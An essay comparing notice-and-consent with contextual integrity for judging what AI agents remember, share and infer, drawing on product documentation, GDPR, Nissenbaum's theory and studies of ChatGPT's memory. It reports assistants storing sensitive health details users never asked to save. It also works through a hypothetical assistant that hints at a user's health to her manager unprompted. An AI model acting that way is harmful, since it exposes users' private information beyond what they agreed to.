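# Contextual Integrity or Consent: Which Should Govern What AI Agents Remember, Share and Infer?

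## How does an AI agent remember, and by what two standards can it be judged?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person through tools, accounts and messages, for example by reading their email, filling in a form or making a booking. Many agents, like the chat assistants they grew out of, now have persistent memory, which means they store information about a person and reuse it in later sessions. OpenAI released the first version of ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since added memory to their assistants, Claude and Gemini.

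An AI agent's memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also moves information out of the setting in which they disclosed it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) uses an older term, "context collapse," for the way details from someone's work, family and hobbies spill together. The article quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who did not want a fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect prompts meant for work. That case is harmless, but a diagnosis or a debt could spill over in the same way. One standard for judging such memory is notice and consent, which makes the person's informed agreement decisive. The other is contextual integrity, a theory of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which relies instead on the norms of the social setting the information came from.

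To illustrate the difference, suppose Ana asks her assistant about side effects and mentions that she is in treatment for depression and that her brother has debts. The assistant keeps both facts. Later she asks for a sleep plan, a message to her manager about a missed deadline, help with an insurance form, and a booking, which the assistant makes through another company's agent.

### From a remark to an output

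A language model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an agent takes a task, works through it and resets, losing whatever it learned. Memory is software around the model that stores text, or something made from text, and later puts some of it back into the context window, which is the text the model can use while it produces an output. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes including a user's full history in every prompt as impractical, even with today's large context windows. So the software has to select, both when it writes to the store and when it reads from it.

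When Ana mentions her treatment, the system saves the conversation in her chat history as a transcript. It then determines whether the remark becomes lasting memory and in what form, a step Nguyen and colleagues call admission. If it admits too much, it stores a passing complaint as a lasting fact about Ana, and if it admits too little, she has to repeat herself. ChatGPT's original memory relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, a background process now builds memory from many conversations without any such request.

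The system can store what Ana says in several forms. A raw log preserves her own words. An extracted fact might read "Ana is in treatment for depression", and a summary would combine that fact with others. An embedding turns the text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which makes them easy to search. Some systems keep a graph that links people, events and facts, so that Ana connects to her brother and her brother to his debts. Everything except the raw log is derived memory, meaning the system wrote it from what Ana said. Derived memory is compact, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that summaries and personas may carry extraction errors forward or generalise from something temporary. For example, a summary could present the effects of one hard winter as a permanent trait.

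The entry may later change. Systems merge duplicates, mark old entries as out of date and combine many small ones into broader descriptions. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT has a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, it revises the memory to say that the user went, without the user having to type the new version.

When Ana asks for a sleep plan, the system searches its store. It can look for entries close in meaning to the request, follow links from one entry to the next, or let the model work out what to look up as it goes. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, explains that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for past information when it is likely to help. Closeness in meaning measures only relevance. An entry about depression is relevant to a sleep plan and arguably just as relevant to a missed deadline, so it could well come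 up when Ana asks for the message to her manager.

The retrieved text then joins Ana's request in the context window, where the model can use it for anything it produces, such as a reply or a web search. ChatGPT, for example, may use remembered details such as location or diet to word its search queries. Ding and colleagues add that a stored preference can silently fix the default values an agent fills in when it calls a tool. An output can therefore depend on Ana's treatment without mentioning it.

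In a corpus of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to governing, repairing or forgetting it.

### Where the fact can sit

Ana's treatment can end up in four places, and in several of them at once.

Saved memories are the most visible form of agent memory. ChatGPT's older system keeps an explicit list of items that the user asked it to remember or that it picked out as useful context. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's equivalent as a set of topics that Claude writes during the conversation.

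Chat history is the record of past conversations. Claude searches it when the user asks, and the search appears as a step in the chat. ChatGPT uses it to personalise replies, and what it derives from the history can change from month to month. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so there may be an independent copy of the fact about Ana's treatment in each.

Files and connected accounts hold things that Ana never told her assistant. ChatGPT can draw on uploaded files and on apps such as Gmail. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature connects to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube, and Google promises that it will offer insights about the user's relationships and the people in their world. If Ana's brother once emailed her about a loan, her inbox holds what he wrote about his debts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and Anthropic's *Release notes* both list features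 from 2026 that connect health data and bank accounts, which are more sensitive.

Finally, a model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are the same for all its users. A conversation changes the weights only if the company trains on it. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Ana could not open and correct a fact in the weights, because it has no entry of its own.

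### What the products do in late 2026

The table below covers the three large consumer assistants. It is based on the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic and, for Gemini, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The source for Gemini's default setting is Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

| Assistant | Memory by default | What the user can see | Chats outside memory |
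|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The help page gives no default for personal accounts; controls vary by plan and region | A summary that may leave things out; sources under some replies | Temporary chats add nothing to memory, but can read it if the user allows that at the start |
| Claude | On for the Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise | A list of everything in memory by topic, open to editing and deletion | Incognito chats stay out of both memory and chat history |
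| Gemini | On for past chats; other Google apps connect only if the user opts in | A list of saved information; usually a label when a reply uses it | Temporary chats do not save activity to the user's account |

Claude has a more restrictive default than ChatGPT on sensitive subjects. It does not store information on topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics unless the user turns on a separate setting. Even with that setting on, it does not store some information, including criminal history and immigration status, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if they share it.

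So if Ana used Claude with its default settings, it should not save a memory of her treatment. The transcript would still be in her history, though, and on a paid plan Claude could search it at her request. It is less clear whether Claude would save the brother's debts. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics doesn't name debt, though it ends with "other similar areas", and Claude normally remembers the people in a user's life. Claude could therefore store the fact about the brother and leave out the one about Ana. The running example assumes an assistant that has stored both, as ChatGPT might, or Claude with the extra setting on.

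Agents make wider use of the same material. Since August 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, has shared one memory with ordinary chat when it runs in the cloud, and details from a task carry over to chat. Google's agent Gemini Spark can use connected apps, chats, location and websites where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. *Gemini Spark* (2026), one person's notes compiled from Google's pages and press coverage, reports that the agent was renamed Task in October and has no separate memory product.

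Other agents keep working between conversations. OpenAI introduced "dots" on September 29. Each has its own cloud computer and works through the apps its user connects. Since late October, a dot can also text its user unprompted, with the same memory it has in the ChatGPT app. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which it calls a proactive agent, on October 21. The release notes announcing dots and Duet don't describe what either one keeps about a person or how much of it that person can inspect.

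### The two standards

Under notice and consent, a use of data is acceptable if the company informed the person and the person agreed or did not opt out. The notice may be a privacy policy, a help page or an on-screen message, and consent may be a click, a switch or continued use of the product. Gemini's connected apps follow the stricter, opt-in version of this standard, because Google connects nothing until the user agrees, while memory that is on by default follows the looser, opt-out version. Judging what the assistant did with the fact of Ana's treatment would mean checking what the company told her and which settings she left on. The subject of the fact and where it went would matter only as far as the notice covered them.

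Contextual integrity is the theory that a system respects privacy when information flows according to the norms of its social context. A social context here is a sphere of life with its own roles, purposes and norms, such as health care, work or friendship, and has nothing to do with a model's context window. Five parameters describe a flow:

- the data subject, the person whom the information is about
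- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent or as the law requires

When Ana asked about side effects, she was both the data subject and the sender, her assistant was the recipient, and the information type was health. The condition, or transmission principle, was roughly that the assistant would use the information to answer her question. When she mentioned the debts, the data subject was her brother, who took no part in the conversation. Judging a later use means filling in the five values again and comparing the new flow with the norms of the context the information came from. Consent is one possible transmission principle.

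### Recalling, sharing and inferring

Ana's later requests require judging three different acts. Her assistant recalls when it uses a stored fact in a new task for her, for example by fitting the sleep plan to her treatment. It shares when it passes information to someone else, such as her manager, her insurer or the other company's agent. It infers when it concludes something nobody told it. For example, it might conclude from the treatment, the request for a sleep plan and the missed deadline that Ana's depression is getting worse, then store that conclusion as derived memory alongside what she told it.

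One message can combine these acts. Suppose the assistant has drawn that conclusion, recalls it while writing to the manager, and blames the missed deadline on "an ongoing health problem". The assistant does not mention depression, but it has still given the manager information about Ana's health. Part of that information is the assistant's guess, because Ana never said that her health caused the delay.

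## Why does notice and consent struggle with agents that remember?

The case for consent starts from people's authority over their own affairs. If Ana wants her assistant to take her depression into account in every task, that is her decision, and a rule that stopped the assistant for her own good would override it. Consent also lets people waive protections they do not want. Someone with a long illness may be glad of an agent that sends their full medical history to every clinic it contacts, while someone else would hate it. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate people's privacy choices, uses a survey in which 203 American adults decided what a future assistant could share. They agreed unanimously on few of the requests, so almost any uniform rule would have gone against somebody's wishes.

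Finally, a court can check consent by looking up what a person clicked, when they clicked it and what wording they saw, without having to settle what patients or siblings normally expect of each other. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this kind of defence, arguing that a user's claims failed because she had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which inform users that their prompts may go to third parties. It is much harder to check whether she understood or expected this.

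### What valid consent requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a demanding standard for consent. Article 4 defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. To be informed, Ana must know at least who will use her data and for what purposes. To give specific consent, she must agree to each purpose, so agreeing to the use of her data for better sleep plans does not cover advertising. Her consent is freely given only if she can refuse without suffering for it, and this is doubtful when a service demands consent to processing it does not need. Article 7 adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so if Ana turned memory on with one tap, she should not have to send a written request to turn it off.

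Under the GDPR, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, so a user has not consented to memory that is on by default, however clear the help page is. Such memory may still be lawful, because consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and a company may instead rely on a contract or its legitimate interests. The rules are stricter for "special category" data, which includes data about health, religious belief and sexual orientation. A company needs a specific exception to process this data, and the obvious one for a consumer assistant is explicit consent.

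### Can anyone choose well?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that notices and choices do not give people real control. Most people do not read privacy notices, many who read them do not understand them, and those who understand them often lack the background to judge the possible consequences. Even perfectly careful readers would still lack real control, because there are too many companies to deal with one by one and because harm often comes from combining facts that were harmless when disclosed separately.

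Persistent memory makes the problem of combination worse. Ana mentioned her treatment on one occasion, asked for a sleep plan on another and missed a deadline on a third, and no one ever asked her about combining these facts.

Solove's dilemma is about how to fix notice and consent. More notices and choices give people more to manage when they already can't keep up. If the law bans certain uses of data instead, it takes the decision away from people who sincerely wanted those uses.

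An assistant could lighten part of that load, since a language model can read and summarise a privacy policy in seconds. But the summary runs into what Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow, condition and exception is too long for people to read or understand, while a short, plain one leaves out the details that matter. A model's summary has the same problem as the short notice. Ana can ask the model questions, which helps, but she has to know what to ask. Otherwise she learns only the details in the summary.

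In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove gave up on making privacy consent genuine. He argued that it is mostly a fiction, both where the law infers it from a failure to opt out and where people click "I agree", as under the GDPR. He proposed treating it as "murky", something between real agreement and none, which would give a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would still have to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. Ana's click could then permit her assistant to remember things, but the company could not cite it to defend a use she had no reason to expect. This seems a sensible repair, though it gives consent a much smaller role, because disputes would be decided by what was reasonable, and someone other than Ana would judge that.

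### Agreeing before anyone knows the use

Even a short, honest notice that everyone read could not describe uses of data that nobody had foreseen. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum, in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), write that informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, but that much of the value of large-scale data analysis comes from patterns and uses nobody foresaw when collecting the data. A company can therefore ask for narrow consent and give up the unexpected benefits, or ask for blanket consent to something it cannot name.

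Agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that permissions granted when someone installs an app rely on the developer knowing what the app will need. An agent works that out only during the task. When Ana turned memory on, nobody could have listed the insurance form, the message to her manager or the other company's booking agent.

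A defender of consent can answer that the company should ask again whenever a new purpose comes up. That works well for a policy change that the company plans months ahead, but it is harder when the new use arises halfway through a booking.

### People who never agreed

Ana's assistant has stored information about her brother's debts, though he has agreed to nothing. Her consent binds only her, so it cannot cover that information. Company policies provide for such cases. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. Gizmodo quotes the clause, which refers to information "you or others share with or send to AI at Meta."

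Asking him would not be simple either, because the company would have to explain why it was contacting him, and he would learn that Ana had been discussing his debts. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, raise a related worry about entries that a colleague or spouse adds to someone's profile. How would that person know what the agent had logged, or correct it?

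Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. People have always discussed their relatives with friends and doctors, and an assistant that refused to hear about anyone else would be useless for a family quarrel. A consent rule must therefore either block an ordinary conversation because the brother hasn't agreed to it, or ignore his lack of consent even if the assistant later tells a stranger about his debts.

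Avoiding assistants would not fully protect him. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "tyranny of the minority", in which a company learns a pattern from the few people who agreed to share their data and applies it to everyone who resembles them.

### How much of ChatGPT's memory did people ask for?

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, looked at what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used their GDPR right of access to get their histories from OpenAI, then donated them to the researchers. The researchers searched the files for records of the internal tool that writes saved memories and found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

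To see who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing such a request. The search detected no request for the other 96%, but it may have missed some. A keyword search would miss "from now on, call me Sam", and it could wrongly count a question about how to save money. The terms listed in the paper are also English, while 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The true share may well be above 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for most entries to have followed a request.

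The researchers had the language model GPT-4o label the content of each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data in 7%. More than half of the 65 people had at least one special-category entry, most often about health. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the 7% in particular is rough. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which ought to include nearly everything stored in someone's account, so GPT-4o must have applied a narrower definition to arrive at 28%.

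The model also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological content, using seven categories from research on how people attribute mental states to others. These labels were more reliable, as the two researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93% of the time. But psychological content is a broad category. Almost three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. Others were more intimate, such as one saying that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

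GPT-4o rated 77% of the memory entries as directly stating or paraphrasing what the person had said, 14% as logically inferred from it, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person's request for "bands like Nirvana" became the memory "User likes Nirvana." The paper's more prominent figure of 84% is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories, so it measures overlap in wording more than accuracy.

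Users may still have consented to the 96% of memories that ChatGPT saved unprompted. OpenAI's documentation told them that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and Dash and colleagues accept that the practice fits that policy. The GDPR attaches consent to purposes rather than individual facts, and a person can agree to note-taking without approving every note. The study did not establish what the donors understood about the feature, or whether they would have objected to it.

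The health entries are harder to defend because, according to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation also described ChatGPT as trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. ChatGPT therefore remembered more than anyone relying on that description had agreed to.

In a workshop version of the paper, Dash and colleagues caution that their donors came from a limited pool in the United States and Europe and that a language model is an imperfect judge. The data also predate ChatGPT's newer background process, which needs no request. The entries include only what users could have inspected, and some systems also hold derived facts that users cannot see.

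### When the purpose changes

Agreeing to a feature as a whole is reasonable only if the feature stays roughly the same. Meta (2025) announced in October that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI products to choose the posts and ads they see, so someone who chats about hiking might get ads for hiking boots. It began notifying users by email and in its apps on October 7. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show ads, and it pointed users to its Ads Preferences tool. That tool adjusts which ads people see but does not stop Meta from using their AI chats to choose those ads, and TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that there was no opt-out.

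Thirty-six organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the plan and make Meta suspend it. Their letter, EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), argues that Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 but did not disclose this advertising use until two years later. It calls for opt-in consent from adults and a ban on making money from young people's data. It also quotes the notice users received by email: "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." Nissenbaum's paradox applies to that sentence, which anyone can understand but which leaves out which conversations count and what Meta concludes from them.

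Meta argued in its defence that many people already expect their activity to shape what they see, so a chat is one more signal, like following a hiking page. People can also decline to use Meta AI, but that choice comes too late for anyone already used to confiding in the assistant, and it bundles two purposes that the GDPR's specificity condition would separate.

Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, checked the companies' pages on December 6, 2026 and found that Meta AI chats still shape ads on Facebook and Instagram, with no switch to stop it. The EU, the UK and South Korea are exceptions. In Japan, a working group of the communications ministry confirmed that Meta uses adults' exchanges with Meta AI for advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). Meta told the group that its privacy policy explains the practice. The group also asked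 Google, LINE Yahoo and TikTok how they handle data, and all four companies said that opting out of advertising use does not automatically delete the information.

Meta has since extended its use of other data as well. It announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that information it gets from other businesses, such as purchases on their websites, would shape people's feeds and AI responses as well as their ads. It kept a setting that lets people refuse this personalisation, but withdrew the one that disconnected the information from their accounts. Meta stressed that it was not collecting any new data, but Barocas and Nissenbaum's objection also applies to new uses of data a company already has.

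An assistant funded by advertising could still offer a choice. Where OpenAI offers personalised ads in ChatGPT, they may draw on past chats and saved memories by default, but Zoltan found that users can turn this off. Meta's case is therefore weaker evidence against consent as a standard than it may seem, because much of the problem was that Meta did not ask for consent.

### Asking at the right moment, or predicting the answer

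One reply to these objections is to ask for consent later, when the agent is about to use a fact. Such a just-in-time prompt might read, "Should I mention your treatment to your manager?" The use is known by then, which answers Barocas and Nissenbaum's objection. A prompt could also come before anything enters memory. Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns people what a system might infer from a message and suggests a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a small test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites less revealing about the user.

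An agent that kept asking users what to retain would interrupt them. Frazier and Joseph expect that some would give up on the agent and others would share everything, as many people do with cookie banners. The company would then have plenty of recorded consent from users who had stopped thinking about what they were agreeing to.

Narrower permissions reduce the damage a careless yes can do. A booking agent might get Ana's calendar for one afternoon but nothing from her chat history. However, someone has to decide what data a task needs, and the survey by Wu and colleagues, which also supplied the *PrivacySIM* figures, suggests that people judge this poorly. Participants imagined training a future assistant and decided which data it could pass to which tool. All but 3% allowed at least some sharing that the task did not require. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and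 participants also believed it was, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with some items, and withheld social security numbers in 46% of cases where the task needed them. Narrow permissions would probably work better if designers set them by default than if users had to fill in another list.

Wu and colleagues therefore tried to predict people's answers. Their system gives a language model a person's past permission choices, along with their age, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. It adds suggestions from a second model, based on the choices of people with similar histories. On questions held out for testing, the system matched the person's own answer 85.1% of the time, but it approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system was limited to high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests,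 and the rest would go back to the user.

With no past choices to learn from, accuracy fell to 66.9%. A program that approved everything would have scored 69%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were approvals. However, that program would also have approved every request that people refused, whereas the system wrongly approved about 31% of them. With one to four past queries to learn from, the system's accuracy was 77.7%.

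Of the four possible answers, the researchers counted only "always share" and "never share" as correct targets. The other two, which on average made up more than half of all answers, gave a yes or a no for now and told the assistant to ask again next time. So the accuracy figures describe only the decisions people were willing to automate. For the rest, a correct prediction of yes or no would still have missed that the person wanted the assistant to ask.

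Predicted consent does not meet the GDPR's definition of consent for a single decision, because a forecast is not a statement or an action by the person. It might still work as delegation. Ana could knowingly authorise a permission assistant to decide for her, much as people let an accountant approve small expenses, and that authorisation would be her consent. This seems defensible if she sets the limits, can see the decisions and can reverse them. Wu and colleagues have a similar arrangement in mind, and present their system as a proof of concept that leaves uncertain cases to the user.

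Delegation has limits, because a system that learns from past choices also learns a user's habit of sharing too much. Ana's choices also don't show what her brother would allow. Delegation is weakest for a new user, because the system has to estimate her answer from demographic details, stated attitudes and other people's decisions. If it approves a request on that basis, it is relying on what people like her tend to accept, before she has decided anything herself.

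## How does contextual integrity judge a flow, and where does it disagree with consent?

Predicting Ana's answer from other people's choices means relying on shared expectations and calling the result consent. Contextual integrity relies on shared expectations openly, then tests whether they are justified. Nissenbaum developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to deal with surveillance in public, for example by cameras or shopper cards. If privacy means secrecy, a person walking down the street has no grounds to object when a company films the walk and stores the footage, because the person is hiding nothing. Nissenbaum drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", in which each area of life has its own standards. She argued that each area, including the public street, also has its own norms for information.

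Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that the 2004 article distinguishes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness concern which information belongs in a context: patients tell doctors about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution concern how the information may then move, for example only in confidence. A flow has to satisfy both. Nissenbaum's later work combines the two kinds in the five-parameter description of a flow.

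### Comparing a flow with the settled norm

Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, turns the theory into a nine-step procedure. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) divides the steps into five that describe a practice and four that evaluate it.

When Ana's assistant tells her manager that "an ongoing health problem" caused the missed deadline, an evaluator begins with the context. Ana mentioned her treatment while asking about side effects, so the information came from health care or something close to it. In the new flow, the data subject is still Ana and the information is still about health, but the sender is now the assistant, the recipient is her manager, and the information passes because the assistant found it useful for the message.

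The evaluator then looks for the entrenched norm, the expectation that people in that setting already share. Roughly, patients give health information in confidence to those who treat or advise them, and employees decide for themselves whether to tell a manager. The assistant's message departs from this norm in both its recipient and the condition under which the information is shared. In passages from the book collected by the university networking consortium Internet2, Nissenbaum calls such a departure a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, meaning that it counts as a violation unless someone can justify the new flow.

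Checking all five parameters can expose a change that people would otherwise miss. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of a video camera in a public place. People can see the passers-by who see them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. The flow has therefore lost reciprocity, one of its transmission principles, even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

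Contextual integrity can misjudge a flow if the wrong context is chosen. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that a platform is not itself a context. If it were, whatever flows the platform allowed would be the normal ones, and nobody could criticise them. A doctor who talks to a patient by phone still owes the patient confidentiality, because the context is health care and the phone is only the medium. Similarly, an assistant's use of something Ana told it can't be defended by saying that the fact never left the context of "using an assistant". Nissenbaum blames the mistake of treating a platform as a context for the failure of Google Buzz, a social network that Google built on its users' email. People use email for many separate parts of their lives, but Google treated it as a single context. Developers could easily repeat the mistake with an assistant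 that has a single memory for health questions, work messages and family quarrels.

### When a breach can be justified

If the analysis stopped there, nearly every new flow would fail under contextual integrity. Nissenbaum accepts that this would be a serious fault, because many new flows do a lot of good and a theory that only defended existing norms could not be used to criticise bad ones. So when a flow breaches a norm, the evaluator moves to a second stage and compares the new flow with the old norm on three levels.

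The evaluator first considers who gains, who loses, and how power shifts among everyone affected. The second level covers ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. The last level, which Nissenbaum regards as the distinctive part of the theory, concerns the purposes of the context itself. One purpose of health care is to cure and prevent disease. If patients fear that their records will reach the wrong people, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which will harm their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore supports the purpose of health care as well as the individual patient's interest in avoiding embarrassment.

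The message to Ana's manager does badly on all three levels, so it is still a breach. She might get some sympathy, but she might also lose standing with someone who has power over her pay, and she had no say in taking that risk. Her manager needs to know when the work will be finished, which the assistant could have said without giving a reason. And if people expected their questions about side effects to reach their employers, many would stop asking them.

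A breach can also be an improvement. Doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality. In the book, Nissenbaum finds this acceptable because it serves the values of health care, a reason she distinguishes from a general trade-off between the patient's interests and other people's.

Nissenbaum gives a long-standing norm the benefit of the doubt because it probably represents a compromise that many parties have already reached. She anticipates the objection that practices often become entrenched because they suit powerful people, and hopes that the second stage will expose such cases. But that depends on someone carrying out the second stage, and Kumar and colleagues report that researchers who use the theory to study technology have mostly stopped after the descriptive part.

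In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum relaxed the procedure in a way that helps with AI agents. When a practice is so new that no older one makes a fair comparison, an evaluator can describe the flow and go directly to interests, values and purposes.

### The norms in symbols

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, put part of the theory into formal logic. They divided norms into positive ones, which describe flows that a context allows, and negative ones, which restrict them. A flow is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and no negative norm forbids it. With P for positive norms and N for negative ones, the rule is:

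acceptable = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

A negative norm counts as satisfied if it doesn't apply to the flow. One example comes from HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. As Nissenbaum states the rule in the 2019 article, a "covered entity", such as a hospital, can disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only with the prior approval of the patient's psychiatrist. In a simplified notation, this becomes:

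covered(s) ∧ patient(r) ∧ (q = r) ∧ (t ∈ psychotherapy notes) → ◇⁻ approved(psychiatrist(q), s)

Here s is the sender, r the recipient, q the data subject and t the type of information. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is among", → means "if this, then that", and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier time". In words, if a covered entity sends a patient psychotherapy notes about that patient, the patient's psychiatrist must already have approved the disclosure to that sender.

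Suppose a positive norm permits hospitals to send patients their own health information, but another rule requires a psychiatrist's approval before they send psychotherapy notes. A hospital may send a patient a blood test result, because the positive norm permits it and the rule about psychotherapy notes does not apply. It may not send the patient the notes without the psychiatrist's approval, even though the positive norm covers them and even if the patient consents. It also may not send the blood test result to a newspaper, because no positive norm permits that.

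The logic includes time because some norms depend on what happened earlier or must happen later. One example is in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial privacy law. According to Shmatikov's lecture slides in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a financial institution that shares a customer's non-public information with an unaffiliated company must notify the customer before or after sharing it. An institution that shares the information first has therefore not yet breached the norm, but it must still notify the customer.

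Barth and colleagues showed that standard procedures for this kind of logic can answer important questions about compliance. A program could in principle check an agent's log of messages against a list of norms. It would first need labels that the logic doesn't supply, such as which address belongs to Ana's manager and whether "an ongoing health problem" counts as health information. The logic also covers only the first stage, so it can't determine whether a breach serves the purposes of medicine.

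Different statements of the theory also differ on what follows when no norm exists. The formal version prohibits the flow, because at least one positive norm must permit it. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is more lenient, and counts a flow as appropriate if it conforms to the norms "or at least" does not contravene them. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, an online guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, calls the absence of a norm a "lacuna" and treats it as a separate outcome, which goes to the second stage as breaches do. This third approach seems best for agents, because few people have settled expectations about what one company's booking agent may tell another's. A default ban would therefore block useful services, while a default permission would favour whichever company acted first.

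### Where consent fits

Contextual integrity still gives consent a role. In the 2015 article, Nissenbaum describes a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver so that the bank can get her credit report from Equifax. The applicant is the data subject, Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the information is the contents of her credit report, and the transmission principle is "with the information subject's signed waiver". Nissenbaum compares a transmission principle to a sluicegate. In this case, consent opens the gate only for that report to pass from Equifax to the bank.

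Information may also pass because the law requires it, because the recipient needs it or is entitled to it, because someone bought it, or because the other side will disclose something in return. Where consent is required, it may have to come from a parent or guardian, and it may not be enough on its own. Nissenbaum objects to treating privacy as only the data subject's control over information. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that Facebook had gathered about its users. People objected that nobody had asked for their consent, but Nissenbaum thinks they also objected to who had received the data.

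Under notice and consent, following the right procedure is enough to justify a flow, but under contextual integrity the content of the flow matters too. In a 2011 article, Nissenbaum argues that substantive norms should limit what companies collect, with whom they share it and under what conditions.

Judging what someone has implicitly consented to depends on these norms. A defender of consent might argue the reverse, that the norms are themselves a form of implicit consent. On this view, when Ana visits a doctor, she implicitly agrees that the doctor may tell a specialist about her symptoms, even if nobody asks her. But to find out what she had implicitly agreed to, we would have to look up what patients normally expect of doctors, so we would be using the norm to decide what the doctor may share.

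In some settings, contextual integrity leaves nearly everything to the individual. Nissenbaum thinks the designer of an app for friends might justifiably require the data subject's consent for every flow. The norm among friends is that they decide what to tell each other.

### Is recalling a fact a flow?

Contextual integrity is fairly easy to apply when Ana's assistant writes to her manager, but harder when the assistant uses her treatment to write a sleep plan. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information "from party (or parties) to party (or parties)". The assistant already had this fact from Ana and has told nobody else, so it is unclear who the two parties are.

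On the strictest reading, contextual integrity doesn't cover recall, because an assistant retrieving its own memory is both sender and recipient. The formal model supports this reading. As Radics (2009) summarises it in the lecture slides *Privacy in Context*, a message adds its content to what the recipient knows. An assistant that sends itself a fact it already has learns nothing, so there is no change for a norm to govern.

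The parties in contextual integrity are people and institutions in social roles, such as doctor, customer or friend. An assistant's memory store passes text to its language model, so calling the store the sender and the model the recipient is technically accurate. But it doesn't help much, because people have no expectations about what a database may pass to a model.

A better answer is that recalling a fact for a different task can breach the original flow. Ana's remark came with the condition that the assistant would use it to answer her question. Using it for something unrelated breaks that condition, much as a friend can betray a confidence long after hearing it. The evaluator can therefore judge the recall without having to find a second flow.

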